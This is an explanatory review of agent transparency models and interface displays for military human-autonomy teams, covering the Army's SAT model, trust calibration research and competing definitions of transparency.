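# Agent transparency models and displays for military autonomous teammates

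## Why an operator needs to see what an autonomous agent is doing

Agent transparency means showing a human operator what an autonomous agent is trying to do, why, and what should happen next. Military human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, took it up because armed forces want one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles while software does the planning. That person still makes the final decision and needs information to base it on. In 2014 the US Army Research Laboratory published the best-known military model of what that information should include. Its researchers then tested the model on simulated robots, convoys and mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles.

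*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated convoy in which a soldier rides in one vehicle and supervises two others, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. Volunteers from a university participant pool played the soldier. A planning agent named RoboLeader recommends leaving the planned route. The soldier has 15 seconds to acknowledge the message and must then accept or reject the new route.

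In each half-hour mission RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of which were wrong. Icons on a map marked possible hazards ahead, such as dense fog or congested traffic, and text messages from a commander confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared. To catch a bad recommendation, the operator had to find the right message in a stream that brought a new one about every 30 seconds, some meant for other units. Meanwhile the operator watched camera feeds for hostile figures and answered 18 questions from command per mission. Nobody missed the deadline, but the simulation eased the time pressure by pausing once the operator clicked "acknowledge", whereas a real convoy would keep moving.

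### From doing the task to approving it

Supervising autonomous machines takes fewer people than controlling each one directly. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, repeats a baseline from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that military uncrewed aircraft have needed at least one operator each. In one DARPA programme, a single mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline and no GPS. Another considered teams of up to 250 robots, far more than anyone could steer by hand. At that scale, the human sets goals and limits, handles exceptions and authorises actions, while the machines do everything else.

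An agent that advises the operator may further increase the number of drones one person can manage. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), participants thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the agent's help and 6.83 without it. The difference is small, and both figures are participants' estimates of their own ability. Participants also followed the agent's recommendations in most instances, which is useful only if the recommendations were good.

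Researchers often place such arrangements on a ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. As Wright and colleagues describe it, RoboLeader is at the fifth step, where the agent carries out a suggestion if the human approves. In the convoy simulation, the vehicles stayed on their original route if the human did not respond. At the sixth step, the agent acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a fixed time. At both steps, the human reviews the agent's plans instead of making them.

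Approving a plan takes less effort than making one, but it also leaves a person knowing less. Someone who works out a detour by hand learns about the situation by checking the roads, the recent reports and the state of each vehicle, which someone approving a finished detour can skip. Human factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", and Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as one form of it, alongside passive monitoring.

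Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that encodes specialist knowledge) and then made the system fail. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control the operator had kept, so a designer can reduce it without removing the automation.

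Military operators also need to see what an agent is doing because their approval is supposed to be meaningful. A 2012 Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons required interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give traceable feedback on the system's status. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from weapons to command and control generally. It adopts a premise from the debate on autonomous weapons that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise acceptable control. Approving the 15-second route change could easily become this kind of button-pressing.

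### Agents, awareness and workload

In this literature, an agent is software that monitors its surroundings and produces courses of action to reach an objective. It may have a robot body, like a small ground robot that follows an infantry squad, or none, like RoboLeader, a program that directs other robots. "Autonomous" has a restricted sense here. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) stress in *Humans and Autonomy* that a military agent remains subordinate to its human supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander.

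Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley, later Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also adopts:

- **Level 1, perception:** noticing the relevant elements of the situation. The operator sees a fog icon on the map, two kilometres ahead.
- **Level 2, comprehension:** understanding what those elements mean together. The operator realises that fog will blind the cameras on the lead vehicle.
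- **Level 3, projection:** anticipating what comes next. The operator expects the fog to lift before the convoy arrives.

The levels build on one another, because an operator who has not noticed fog cannot project its effect. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis that found 47 studies, several of them military, in which situation awareness predicted performance. They add that an operator who oversees an AI system needs to be aware not only of the terrain but also of the system's status, what information it has, and how well it is likely to perform. The Army's model of transparency borrows Endsley's three-part structure to support this awareness, with displays of the agent's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its projected outcomes.

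Workload is the demand that a task places on the person doing it. The convoy operator who must judge a detour, scan for gunmen and answer the commander within the same minute has a high workload, even though each job is simple. Researchers commonly measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Workload limits transparency, since every extra line of explanation gives the operator more to read. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, the report that introduced the Army model, expected workload to rise with the amount of information. They thought that designers could offset part of the increase by having the agent calculate things, such as the odds of success, that the operator would otherwise work out mentally.

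### Trust, and the ways reliance goes wrong

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. An operator can trust a route planner and still plot the route by hand because there is no time to set the planner up. A trust questionnaire and a count of accepted recommendations can therefore give conflicting results.

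Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. An operator with calibrated trust might accept a planner's road routes quickly but check its cross-country routes carefully because the planner's terrain data are poor. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of having them.

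Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these failures their usual names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. Research on agents that make recommendations applies the two words more narrowly, to single decisions, as Chen and colleagues do:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Proper use | Disuse |
| **Agent is wrong** | Misuse | Correct rejection |

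A convoy operator who accepts an agent's detour around fog that has already cleared is misusing the agent, while rejecting a detour around a real ambush is disuse. Calibrated trust should lead the operator to accept the agent's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones. Researchers can score all four outcomes with the methods of signal detection theory.

Disuse often begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers tend to forget how rare the events they want to detect are. Suppose one stretch of road in a hundred hides a threat, and an alarm catches every threat but also goes off on 5% of the safe stretches. There will be about five false alarms for each true one. Users will soon learn to ignore the alarm, even though it is quite accurate by most standards.

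Much misuse stems from complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because the operator assumes it is right. For example, a complacent operator absorbed in the camera feeds might click "accept" on every detour without looking at the commander's latest message. Inexperience, high workload and a long run of correct advice encourage complacency, according to Wright and colleagues. Personality may matter less than expected. In an experiment reported by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of "complacency potential" caught 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

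Complacency is also hard to distinguish from the more reasonable behavior of an operator who defers to an agent because they know too little to overrule it with confidence. Wright and colleagues counted each acceptance of a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency and looked at decision times as a second clue, but they concede that an operator may instead go along with an agent for lack of knowledge. The difference matters for design because an explanation gives an under-informed operator the information they lack, but it helps an inattentive operator only if they read it.

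### Why a reliability figure is not enough

Operators accept or reject an agent's recommendations one at a time. If they know how often the agent is right on average, they can match their overall trust to that rate, but they can't identify the bad recommendations from that rate alone.

Suppose an operator knows only that an agent is right 80% of the time. If accepting a bad recommendation and rejecting a good one are equally bad, the best policy is to accept everything. The operator then makes 80 right decisions in 100 but catches none of the 20 errors, so the human adds nothing. An operator who instead rejects one recommendation in five at random, to match the agent's error rate, averages only 68 right decisions in 100 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Considering the stakes doesn't help much. If accepting a bad route does more than four times as much harm as refusing a good one, the best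 blanket policy is to reject everything, which makes the agent useless.

An overall success rate can also hide large swings in reliability. An agent that is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog will average 80% if a third of its recommendations come in fog. An operator who always expects it to be right 80% of the time will trust it too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. An overall success rate can't give the operator what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is trust that follows such changes from moment to moment, or functional specificity, which is trust that distinguishes between the things a system does well and badly.

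Making the agent more reliable is worth doing, but it does not remove the problem. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, and operators learn to stop checking during the long runs of good advice between them. They may then be least prepared to catch an error when one does occur.

The operator needs evidence about the case at hand. If RoboLeader gives fog as its reason for the detour, an operator who has just read that the fog has cleared can see that the reason no longer holds. If the fog were still there, the same explanation would justify accepting the detour. This is why Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A display that shows an agent to be unreliable should lower the operator's trust in it.

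The National Academies conclude that real-time transparency can significantly compensate for the performance people lose by being out of the loop. A fairly small group of laboratories has done most of the work on the narrower question of whether it does so for a busy soldier supervising several vehicles.

### Who did the research

The Army Research Laboratory is at the centre of that group. Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes, Julia Wright and their colleagues there developed the model and ran many of the experiments, often with researchers and participants from the University of Central Florida. The laboratory's RoboLeader research programme dates from 2010, before the transparency model existed.

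Much of the money came from the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a programme of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon announced the initiative in June 2013 (Cronk, 2013, *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*). Officials chose seven projects from more than 50 proposals and expected to spend about $45 million over three years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost saving advancements in autonomous technology*. The initiative sponsored the 2014 report that set out the Army model.

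Two of its projects produced most of the transparency experiments outside the convoy studies. In IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), the three services worked together on software that helps one operator defend a base with aerial, ground and surface vehicles. The Autonomous Squad Member was a small ground robot for infantry squads. The Army laboratory worked on it with the Naval Research Laboratory, according to the Army laboratory's release, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018). In both projects the human could overrule the agent.

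Australia's defence science organisation, DST Group, later studied the subject with university partners. Their work began with a review of five American studies that had varied the level of transparency and measured the effects on performance, response time, workload, situation awareness and trust.

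## The three levels of the situation awareness-based agent transparency model

The Army Research Laboratory's 2014 model, usually shortened to SAT, sorts the information an agent could show its operator into three levels. Level 1 is what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, Level 2 is why, and Level 3 is what will probably happen as a result.

Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface: how well it lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), the Australian review of the five American studies, instead describes transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The claim that transparency improves awareness of the agent would then be true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

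The Army's wording does not fully avoid this problem, because an interface that nobody could comprehend would not count as transparent, however much it displayed. Experimenters get around the problem by calling one display more transparent than another if it shows more of the information in the three levels. They then measure whether operators understand or decide better.

### One detour at all three levels

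Suppose a small robot carrying supplies behind an infantry squad changes course to avoid an area where someone has reported gunfire. The table shows what a soldier might see at each level. The questions follow *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021), a talk that put the model in plain words.

| Level | Question | Contents in the 2014 model | What the robot's display might show |
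|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | Current state, goals, intentions, proposed actions | Going to the rally point. Leaving the track for the eastern tree line. Battery at 70%. |
| **2** | Why is the agent doing it? | Reasoning, and the constraints and affordances behind the plan | Gunfire near the track 40 minutes ago. Trees give cover. The western route is too steep. |
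| **3** | What should the operator expect? | Predicted consequences, likelihood of success, uncertainty | Arrival 12 minutes late with 35% battery. Success likely, but the ground may be soft. |

Constraints limit what the agent can do, and affordances are features of the situation that help it. In an early design for the Autonomous Squad Member, a hazard icon on the map marked rough ground that might make the robot overheat. A green eye marked an affordance, a place where nothing blocked the robot's view.

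Each level can expose a different mistake. At Level 1, the soldier can see if the robot is heading for yesterday's rally point. At Level 2, a soldier who knows that the gunfire has stopped can see that the robot's reason for the detour no longer holds. Even if the reason is sound, the soldier can see at Level 3 that the plan is a bad one if the projected delay is 12 minutes and the squad needs its ammunition in five.

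Level 2 transparency matters most when the human has information the agent lacks. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that plans around three constraints. An operator may know from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant and tell the agent to ignore it. Unless the agent lists its constraints, the operator may never realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

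### What the model took from earlier theories

Chen and colleagues took the three-level structure from Endsley, whose levels describe a person's knowledge of the whole situation, including terrain, weather and enemy. The SAT levels instead describe kinds of information about the agent. A soldier can therefore have a Level 3 display on the screen but lack Level 3 awareness because they haven't looked at it. Conversely, a soldier who has walked with the robot for months may see it turn towards the trees and know, without a display, that it will be late. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that in familiar tasks people can infer an agent's intent from very little.

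The second source is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995 to describe rational software agents. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) defines beliefs as what the agent knows, desires as what it wants to bring about, and intentions as the desires it is currently acting on. The agent updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, selects a goal, and carries out a plan. In the detour example, the robot believes that there was gunfire near the track. Its desires are to reach the rally point and to save its battery, and its current intention is to reach the rally point. SAT puts goals and intentions at Level 1, while beliefs mostly appear at Level 2, as reasons.

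A designer can build a SAT display quite directly on top of a BDI agent, because the program stores its beliefs and goals as explicit statements that are easy to log. This is harder with other agents. In their systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out that people can find the reasoning of AI systems difficult or even impossible to understand. If a planner has learned its behaviour from data and stores no explicit reasons, someone has to write the Level 2 text after the fact, and it may not match what actually produced the plan. SAT specifies what kind of reason to display but provides no way to check whether the agent actually acted on that reason.

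The model draws on the work of John Lee, first author of *Trust in automation*, for three things that people need to know about a machine before they can trust it appropriately. Purpose is what the machine is for and whether the operator is using it that way. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the task. For instance, an operator should know whether an uncrewed vehicle only watches an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance. Performance is how well the machine works. A vehicle might be unreliable on some terrain but mark threats accurately with its laser pointer. Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, in a simplified form. These "3Ps" connect the model to trust, which Endsley's theory and BDI barely cover.

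### Whether an operator needs all three levels

Chen and colleagues state explicitly that the SAT levels, unlike Endsley's, do not build on one another, so a display can make good use of Level 3 without covering both Levels 1 and 2. The levels describe different aspects of the agent, and an operator may not need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation, the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3) may be enough.

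If the robot comes under fire, for example, a soldier with three seconds to decide might need to read only "moving behind the wall" and "likely to get there undamaged". The soldier would not have time to read why the robot chose the wall over the ditch.

However, the agent's projection depends on its beliefs, and an operator who is not shown the Level 2 reasons cannot spot an outdated one, such as the fog that had cleared in the convoy task. Levels 1 and 3 are more likely to suffice when the agent's information is at least as recent as the operator's, and least likely when the operator has reports that the agent has not seen. Such reports are a large part of the reason for having a human approve the plan.

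An experiment could show when it is safe to leave out Level 2, the agent's reasoning, but the main experiments on the model did not include the necessary comparison. As Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe them, the Autonomous Squad Member and IMPACT studies added levels in order, starting from either Level 1 or Levels 1 and 2 and building up to all three, sometimes with uncertainty information added. No participants saw Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2. If people did better with all three levels than with the first two, projections helped people who already had the agent's reasons, but we don't know whether projections would have helped without them.

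Stacking the levels also confounds the kind of information with the amount. The display with the most levels always shows the most information, so a good result might come from the projections or just from the extra information, and a bad result might come from clutter. A better design would vary reasons and projections independently, giving four displays (Level 1 alone, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and all three), and would test each with and without time pressure.

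### From the display to the decision

Chen and colleagues propose that suitable information in the interface makes the agent more transparent, so the operator understands how reliable it is and what affects its reliability. In their account, this understanding calibrates the operator's trust, which leads to an appropriate "automation usage decision" (whether to use the agent or override it) and so improves performance.

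Chen and colleagues' boldest prediction is that transparency will produce low trust in an unreliable agent, moderate trust in a somewhat unreliable one and high trust in a perfect one. Transparency should therefore widen the difference in trust between reliable and unreliable agents, but it need not raise average trust.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that operators rate their trust in an agent from 1 to 7. With a sparse display, they give a good agent 4.6 and a poor agent 4.2. With a fuller display, they give the good agent 5.8 and the poor one 2.4. Average trust falls from 4.4 to 4.1, but the gap between the agents grows, as the model predicts, from 0.4 to 3.4. An experimenter who tested only the good agent would see trust rise and could not tell whether operators had become better judges or just liked an agent that explained itself.

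The published results do not fit the model's prediction very well. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarised the Autonomous Squad Member and IMPACT experiments and reported that operators saw transparent agents as more trustworthy. By 2021 Chen was describing a general tendency for trust to rise with transparency. Chen also cited an Australian experiment in which Level 3 information may have led people to trust an unreliable agent too much, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

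Trust falls when agents fail, but the display may not be the reason. *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, a U.S. Army account of an experiment, reports that people lost confidence in a robot after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was open about its reasoning. *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of a security robot that judged threats, found that trust responded appropriately to the robot's behaviour and to signs of danger, while transparency about the basis for its judgements had only minor effects. Both results suggest that people calibrate their trust largely by watching what a machine does. If so, displays should matter most when the operator cannot see how a decision turned out, or must act before finding out.

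*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust Across Multiple Timescales* reports a result more favorable to the model. In an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones, trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency increased the number of correct rejections. This roughly matches the model's goal of making operators better at refusing bad advice, whether or not they feel more trusting overall.

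The 2014 prediction is also in some tension with what the laboratory wrote later. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues state that transparency can *improve* trust in a less reliable agent, because an agent that reveals when it is uncertain earns trust in its ability to know its limits. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of trust. An operator may trust a particular recommendation less but trust the agent more as an adviser, much as people value a doctor who admits to being unsure. Researchers would then have to specify in advance which kind of trust they are measuring and whether it should rise or fall, because otherwise either result would count as support.

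A display may also improve decisions without changing trust. An operator who reads "gunfire near the track" and knows that the shooting has stopped can reject the detour without trusting the agent any more or less. To show that a display improves decisions by changing trust, researchers would need to find that the display changes trust and that this change accounts for the better decisions. Finding that a display improved both is not enough, since the two improvements might be unrelated.

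### The 2018 revision: two-way communication and team roles

The original model covers only what the operator needs to know about the agent. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), which proposes its own framework for human-AI teams, criticises it for neglecting what the agent needs to know. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had already addressed much of this criticism in their revision, the Dynamic SAT model. They argued in 2018 that agents were turning from tools into teammates, and that teammates have to understand each other.

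Transparency in the model is two-way, so the human and the agent share their goals, reasoning and expectations with each other. If the supply robot's display shows that it has classified the squad as resting, a soldier can tell it that the squad is taking cover. The soldier can also question the robot's reasons, change its priorities or correct its forecast. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues want every part of a transparency display to allow this "tweaking", so that each part works as a control as well as a source of information.

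The revision also adds information about the team. The agent should show which tasks are assigned to it, which to the human and which to both. Without this, a soldier might assume that the robot is watching the left flank when its software has assigned that job to the soldier. A display could clearly show the robot's route, reasons and expected arrival and still not reveal this mismatch.

Finally, the three levels now influence one another during a mission. The 2018 paper illustrates this with an autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree determines which obstacles matter and which arrival the vehicle predicts. After reaching the tree, the vehicle uses what it has learned to plan a clear route to the sign, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because its prediction was wrong, it has a new goal of getting out of the mud, and the cycle starts again.

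This is a fair description of how a planning agent behaves, but it makes the model harder to test. There are six possible one-way influences among three components, and the revised model includes all six, so no observed influence of one component on another could count against it. The revision also seems inconsistent with the same paper's description of the three levels as "independent". The most likely reading is that a designer can display one level without another, but the levels are connected inside the agent.

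The two-way part of the model was still a proposal when it was published. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wrote that the benefit of the human giving the agent similar information remained to be seen, since the experiments they reviewed had tested displays that informed the human. They suggested adding a chat box to the IMPACT simulation, which would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could interpret ordinary language well.

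They also hoped that two-way communication would reduce human bias, and cited a flight-planning experiment by Smith, McCoy and Layton. Of the participants who saw a poor recommendation from the system before exploring the problem themselves, 36% chose it. This is good evidence that seeing a recommendation first can bias people, but little evidence that two-way communication would help. Letting people think before they see the recommendation might be enough, without any conversation.

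### What the model leaves to the designer

Experiments could refute parts of the SAT model by showing that well-made displays of an agent's reasons and projections do not help people judge its advice, or that they regularly make people trust bad agents more. The division into levels is a classification, which experiments can show to be more or less useful but not false.

The model gives little guidance on how much information a display should show. Chen and colleagues call for the "appropriate" level, but the only test of what is appropriate is whether it leads to calibrated trust and good decisions. When a display fails, a defender of the model can always reply that the display showed too much or too little. To rule out this reply, a designer would have to specify the amount beforehand for a given task and time limit.

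The model also leaves open how to present the information. The 2014 report collects many options without ranking them. A designer could explain the choice of one vehicle over another in a sentence, or draw the vehicles that would arrive soonest as larger icons and fade those with unsuitable equipment. Both are Level 2 displays, but a busy operator could take in the icons at a glance and would have to stop to read the sentence. Wording may matter too. Daronnat (2022) used the SAT levels to study explanations and found that descriptive ones had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones.

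A display can present reasons in a fixed order with every decision or only when the operator asks. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) calls these sequential and demand-driven transparency. Li and colleagues recommend reasons and projections during planning and brief status cues during execution. SAT is compatible with any of these choices.

The contents of each level are not fully settled. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They assign uncertainty to Level 3, but their design for the squad robot puts a warning that the robot lacks information about cover from enemy fire at Level 2. Other frameworks based on Endsley's work assign information to different levels than SAT does. Li and colleagues put goals at Level 2 and planned actions at Level 3, whereas SAT puts both at Level 1. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*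 puts a decision with no explanation at Level 0, but SAT puts a proposed action at Level 1.

Experimenters have also implemented the levels differently. According to Bhaskara, the fullest display in an IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues added statements about what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In an Autonomous Squad Member experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues used one to three red blocks to show how heavily the robot expected to use its resources, and put uncertainty in a separate display. Both additions belong to Level 3, but the statement about fog gives the operator a reason to doubt the agent, while the red blocks give a forecast to plan around. There is no reason to expect them to affect trust in the same way.

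The evidence on the SAT levels is difficult to combine. Eight of the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues used SAT, more than any other model. They also cite an earlier review, which concluded that attempts to validate transparency models were largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers disagreed about which information belonged to which level. Two studies of "Level 3" may therefore reach opposite results because their displays showed different information, so it makes sense to compare the displays first.

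## Other definitions of transparency in human factors research

The Army laboratory defines transparency as a quality of an interface. Other researchers use the word for the operator's understanding, the inner structure of an algorithm, or automation that nobody notices. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart find considerable ambiguity in how the term is used in debates on AI, too. A designer who follows one definition can easily build a display that is opaque under another.

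### What Lyons wants a robot to convey

In 2013 Joseph Lyons, then at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, objected that researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, often as an explanation of a robot's odd behaviour or a figure for its reliability. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposed that a robot, or the wider system around it, should convey four "models" of itself and its world:

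- **Intentional model:** what the robot is for, and the broad rules by which it deals with people. If it can override an order, users should know when and why it might.
- **Task model:** its current task, goals, progress, capabilities and errors. A rescue drone that hovers over one spot looks normal to someone who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life. It looks faulty to someone who thinks it is flying home.
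- **Analytical model:** how it reaches decisions. Suppose it locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over when someone has tampered with the sensors.
- **Environment model:** what it has recognised about terrain, weather, threats and time pressure. A drone that climbs to avoid hostile forces should report that its sensors work less well at that height.

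Much of this overlaps with SAT, but the intentional model consists of facts that stay true from one mission to the next. Lyons therefore counts training, as well as the interface, as a source of transparency. A soldier who learned in a classroom that the robot never enters buildings doesn't need to see that on the screen. Lyons also advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because deeper knowledge of the robot could change how people rely on it. That caution applies to the convoy experiments, which recruited from a university participant pool.

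Lyons adds two "robot-of-human" models. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model is the robot's estimate of the operator's mental, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might offer to take on more of the work.

Despite the name, this information still goes to the operator, who can see what the robot has inferred about them and notice mistakes. The requirement is demanding because the robot has to detect fatigue or frustration before it can report them. A wrong estimate could also lead the robot to take over from an operator who was coping well.

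### Transparency as one requirement among several

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two characteristics that designers should build into automated agents from the start. Observability means users can see an agent's current and upcoming actions in the context of the process it is working on. Directability means users can redirect the agent fluently when they see a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many human-machine systems perform adequately only because resourceful people compensate for machines that communicate little.

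Observability in this sense covers roughly SAT's Level 1 and part of Level 3, and does not explicitly require the agent's reasons. However, it requires more context than SAT does. For example, a drone that reports "Descending to 500 metres" is not observable unless the operator can also see the 600-metre hill in front of it.

Directability had no counterpart in the original SAT model. A reject button is a weak form of it, because an operator who agrees with the agent's choice of aircraft but not its route needs a way to change the route alone. Without one, a better display may only make a mistake easier to see.

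Later researchers added to observability and directability. Chen lists a 2014 framework by Johnson and colleagues that adds predictability, and cites a 2016 Defense Science Board study that counted low observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems. The meaning of directability has also changed. The National Academies glossary uses a definition from Johnson and Bradshaw in which each team member can influence the others. An agent that obeys every order but cannot influence its operator would meet Christoffersen and Woods's definition but not this newer one.

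*IMPACT* (Hou, 2020) presents a Canadian model in which an agent must exhibit intention, measurability, predictability, agility, communication and transparency to gain and keep human trust. The model takes its name from their initials and is unrelated to the American base-defence project also called IMPACT. Because Hou lists intention and predictability separately, "transparency" must mean less here than in SAT, where it includes the agent's intent and future plans. Hou used the model to design a decision aid for engaging targets. Experts in a large joint exercise with several uncrewed vehicles gave positive feedback on the aid, which supports it as a whole but can't show which of the six characteristics helped.

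### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

All these researchers want the operator to see into the agent. In remote operation and computer networking, engineers use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe technology so unobtrusive that users feel they are dealing with the task directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the two senses "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" and suggest reviving an older word, "apparency", for seeing-into.

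Their main example of seeing-through is MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, so that the new model would handle like earlier 737s. Boeing assumed the function would work reliably in the background and left it out of the pilots' manual and transition training. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered it. The pilots tried to counter a system they could not see or understand, and both aircraft crashed.

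Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that automation should always be visible. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year, and few drivers would benefit from being told about each correction. Hiding automation is reasonable when it rarely fails and nobody needs to step in. The software that keeps a drone level can probably be hidden for this reason, but an agent that asks a soldier to approve its plan has to be visible.

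In ecological interface design, "seeing through" has another meaning: the operator looks through the display, and through any automation, to the problem. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this approach around 1990, mainly for process plants. The designer draws the constraints of the task, such as the balance between water flowing into and out of a tank. An ecological display is supposed to give operators a better view of the problem, whereas MCAS hid the automation without giving pilots that view.

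An ecological display for a drone operator might draw a ring around each aircraft on the map to show how far it can fly and still return. The ring shrinks as fuel runs down or a headwind rises. If an agent recommends a drone whose ring falls short of the target, the operator can see without reading the agent's reasoning that the drone cannot get there and back.

Ecological displays work best where physical laws set the limits. No equation defines the area where an ambush might be, so any boundary drawn around it would be a guess. The display also depends on its sensors. If an ecological display had used the same faulty sensor as MCAS, it would have shown the pilots a false picture of the climb. An operator who can see that a plan is bad may still want to know why the agent proposed it, since the same error could affect the next plan.

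### Transparency and explanation

The National Academies begin with Endsley, Bolte and Jones's definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". They divide transparency into two components. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing. Explainability retrospectively provides the logic or reasons behind the system's actions and recommendations.

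The committee expects people in fast-moving operations to decide mainly from the real-time display. It expects explanations mostly to improve their mental model, their idea of how the system works, for later operations. The committee presents this as its opinion, not as an experimental result.

The distinction is hard to apply to an agent that gives advice. RoboLeader's reason for a detour, "Dense fog ahead", is an explanation, but the operator reads it before the convoy turns. The Academies allow for explanations before a decision when there is time, and they include an agent's reasons in the information a transparent system should provide. In practice the difference seems to be length. An operator with 15 seconds can use a one-line reason but has to wait until the debriefing for a full account of how the agent compared six routes.

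The Delft dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) instead defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying that information by connecting it to other information. If a rescue robot proposes searching the kitchen, it is being transparent. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it is also explaining. Verhagen and two colleagues first published this distinction in 2021.

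Verhagen uses separate words for the effect on the user. A system is interpretable if people can work out for themselves what the disclosed information means, and understandable if the agent has also clarified it, which saves them effort. Under these definitions, SAT's Level 2, the agent's reasoning, is mostly explanation rather than transparency.

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, also has a framework based on situation awareness, which Sanneman and Shah published in 2020. As Verhagen describes it, an AI system should explain what it did or decided (for perception), why it did so (for comprehension) and what it might do next (for projection). This is close to SAT, except that all three count as explanation. The Army laboratory would therefore call the message "drone 2 will arrive in six minutes" Level 3 transparency, while Sanneman and Shah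 would call it an explanation. Verhagen would call it transparency unless the agent also said why.

Other explainable AI researchers call an algorithm "transparent" if it is simple enough to interpret directly, such as a short decision tree, unlike a neural network that someone has to explain afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues point out that the field originally developed both approaches for programmers. Even a perfectly readable decision tree doesn't help a soldier if none of it appears on the screen.

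### Whose transparency, in which direction, and when

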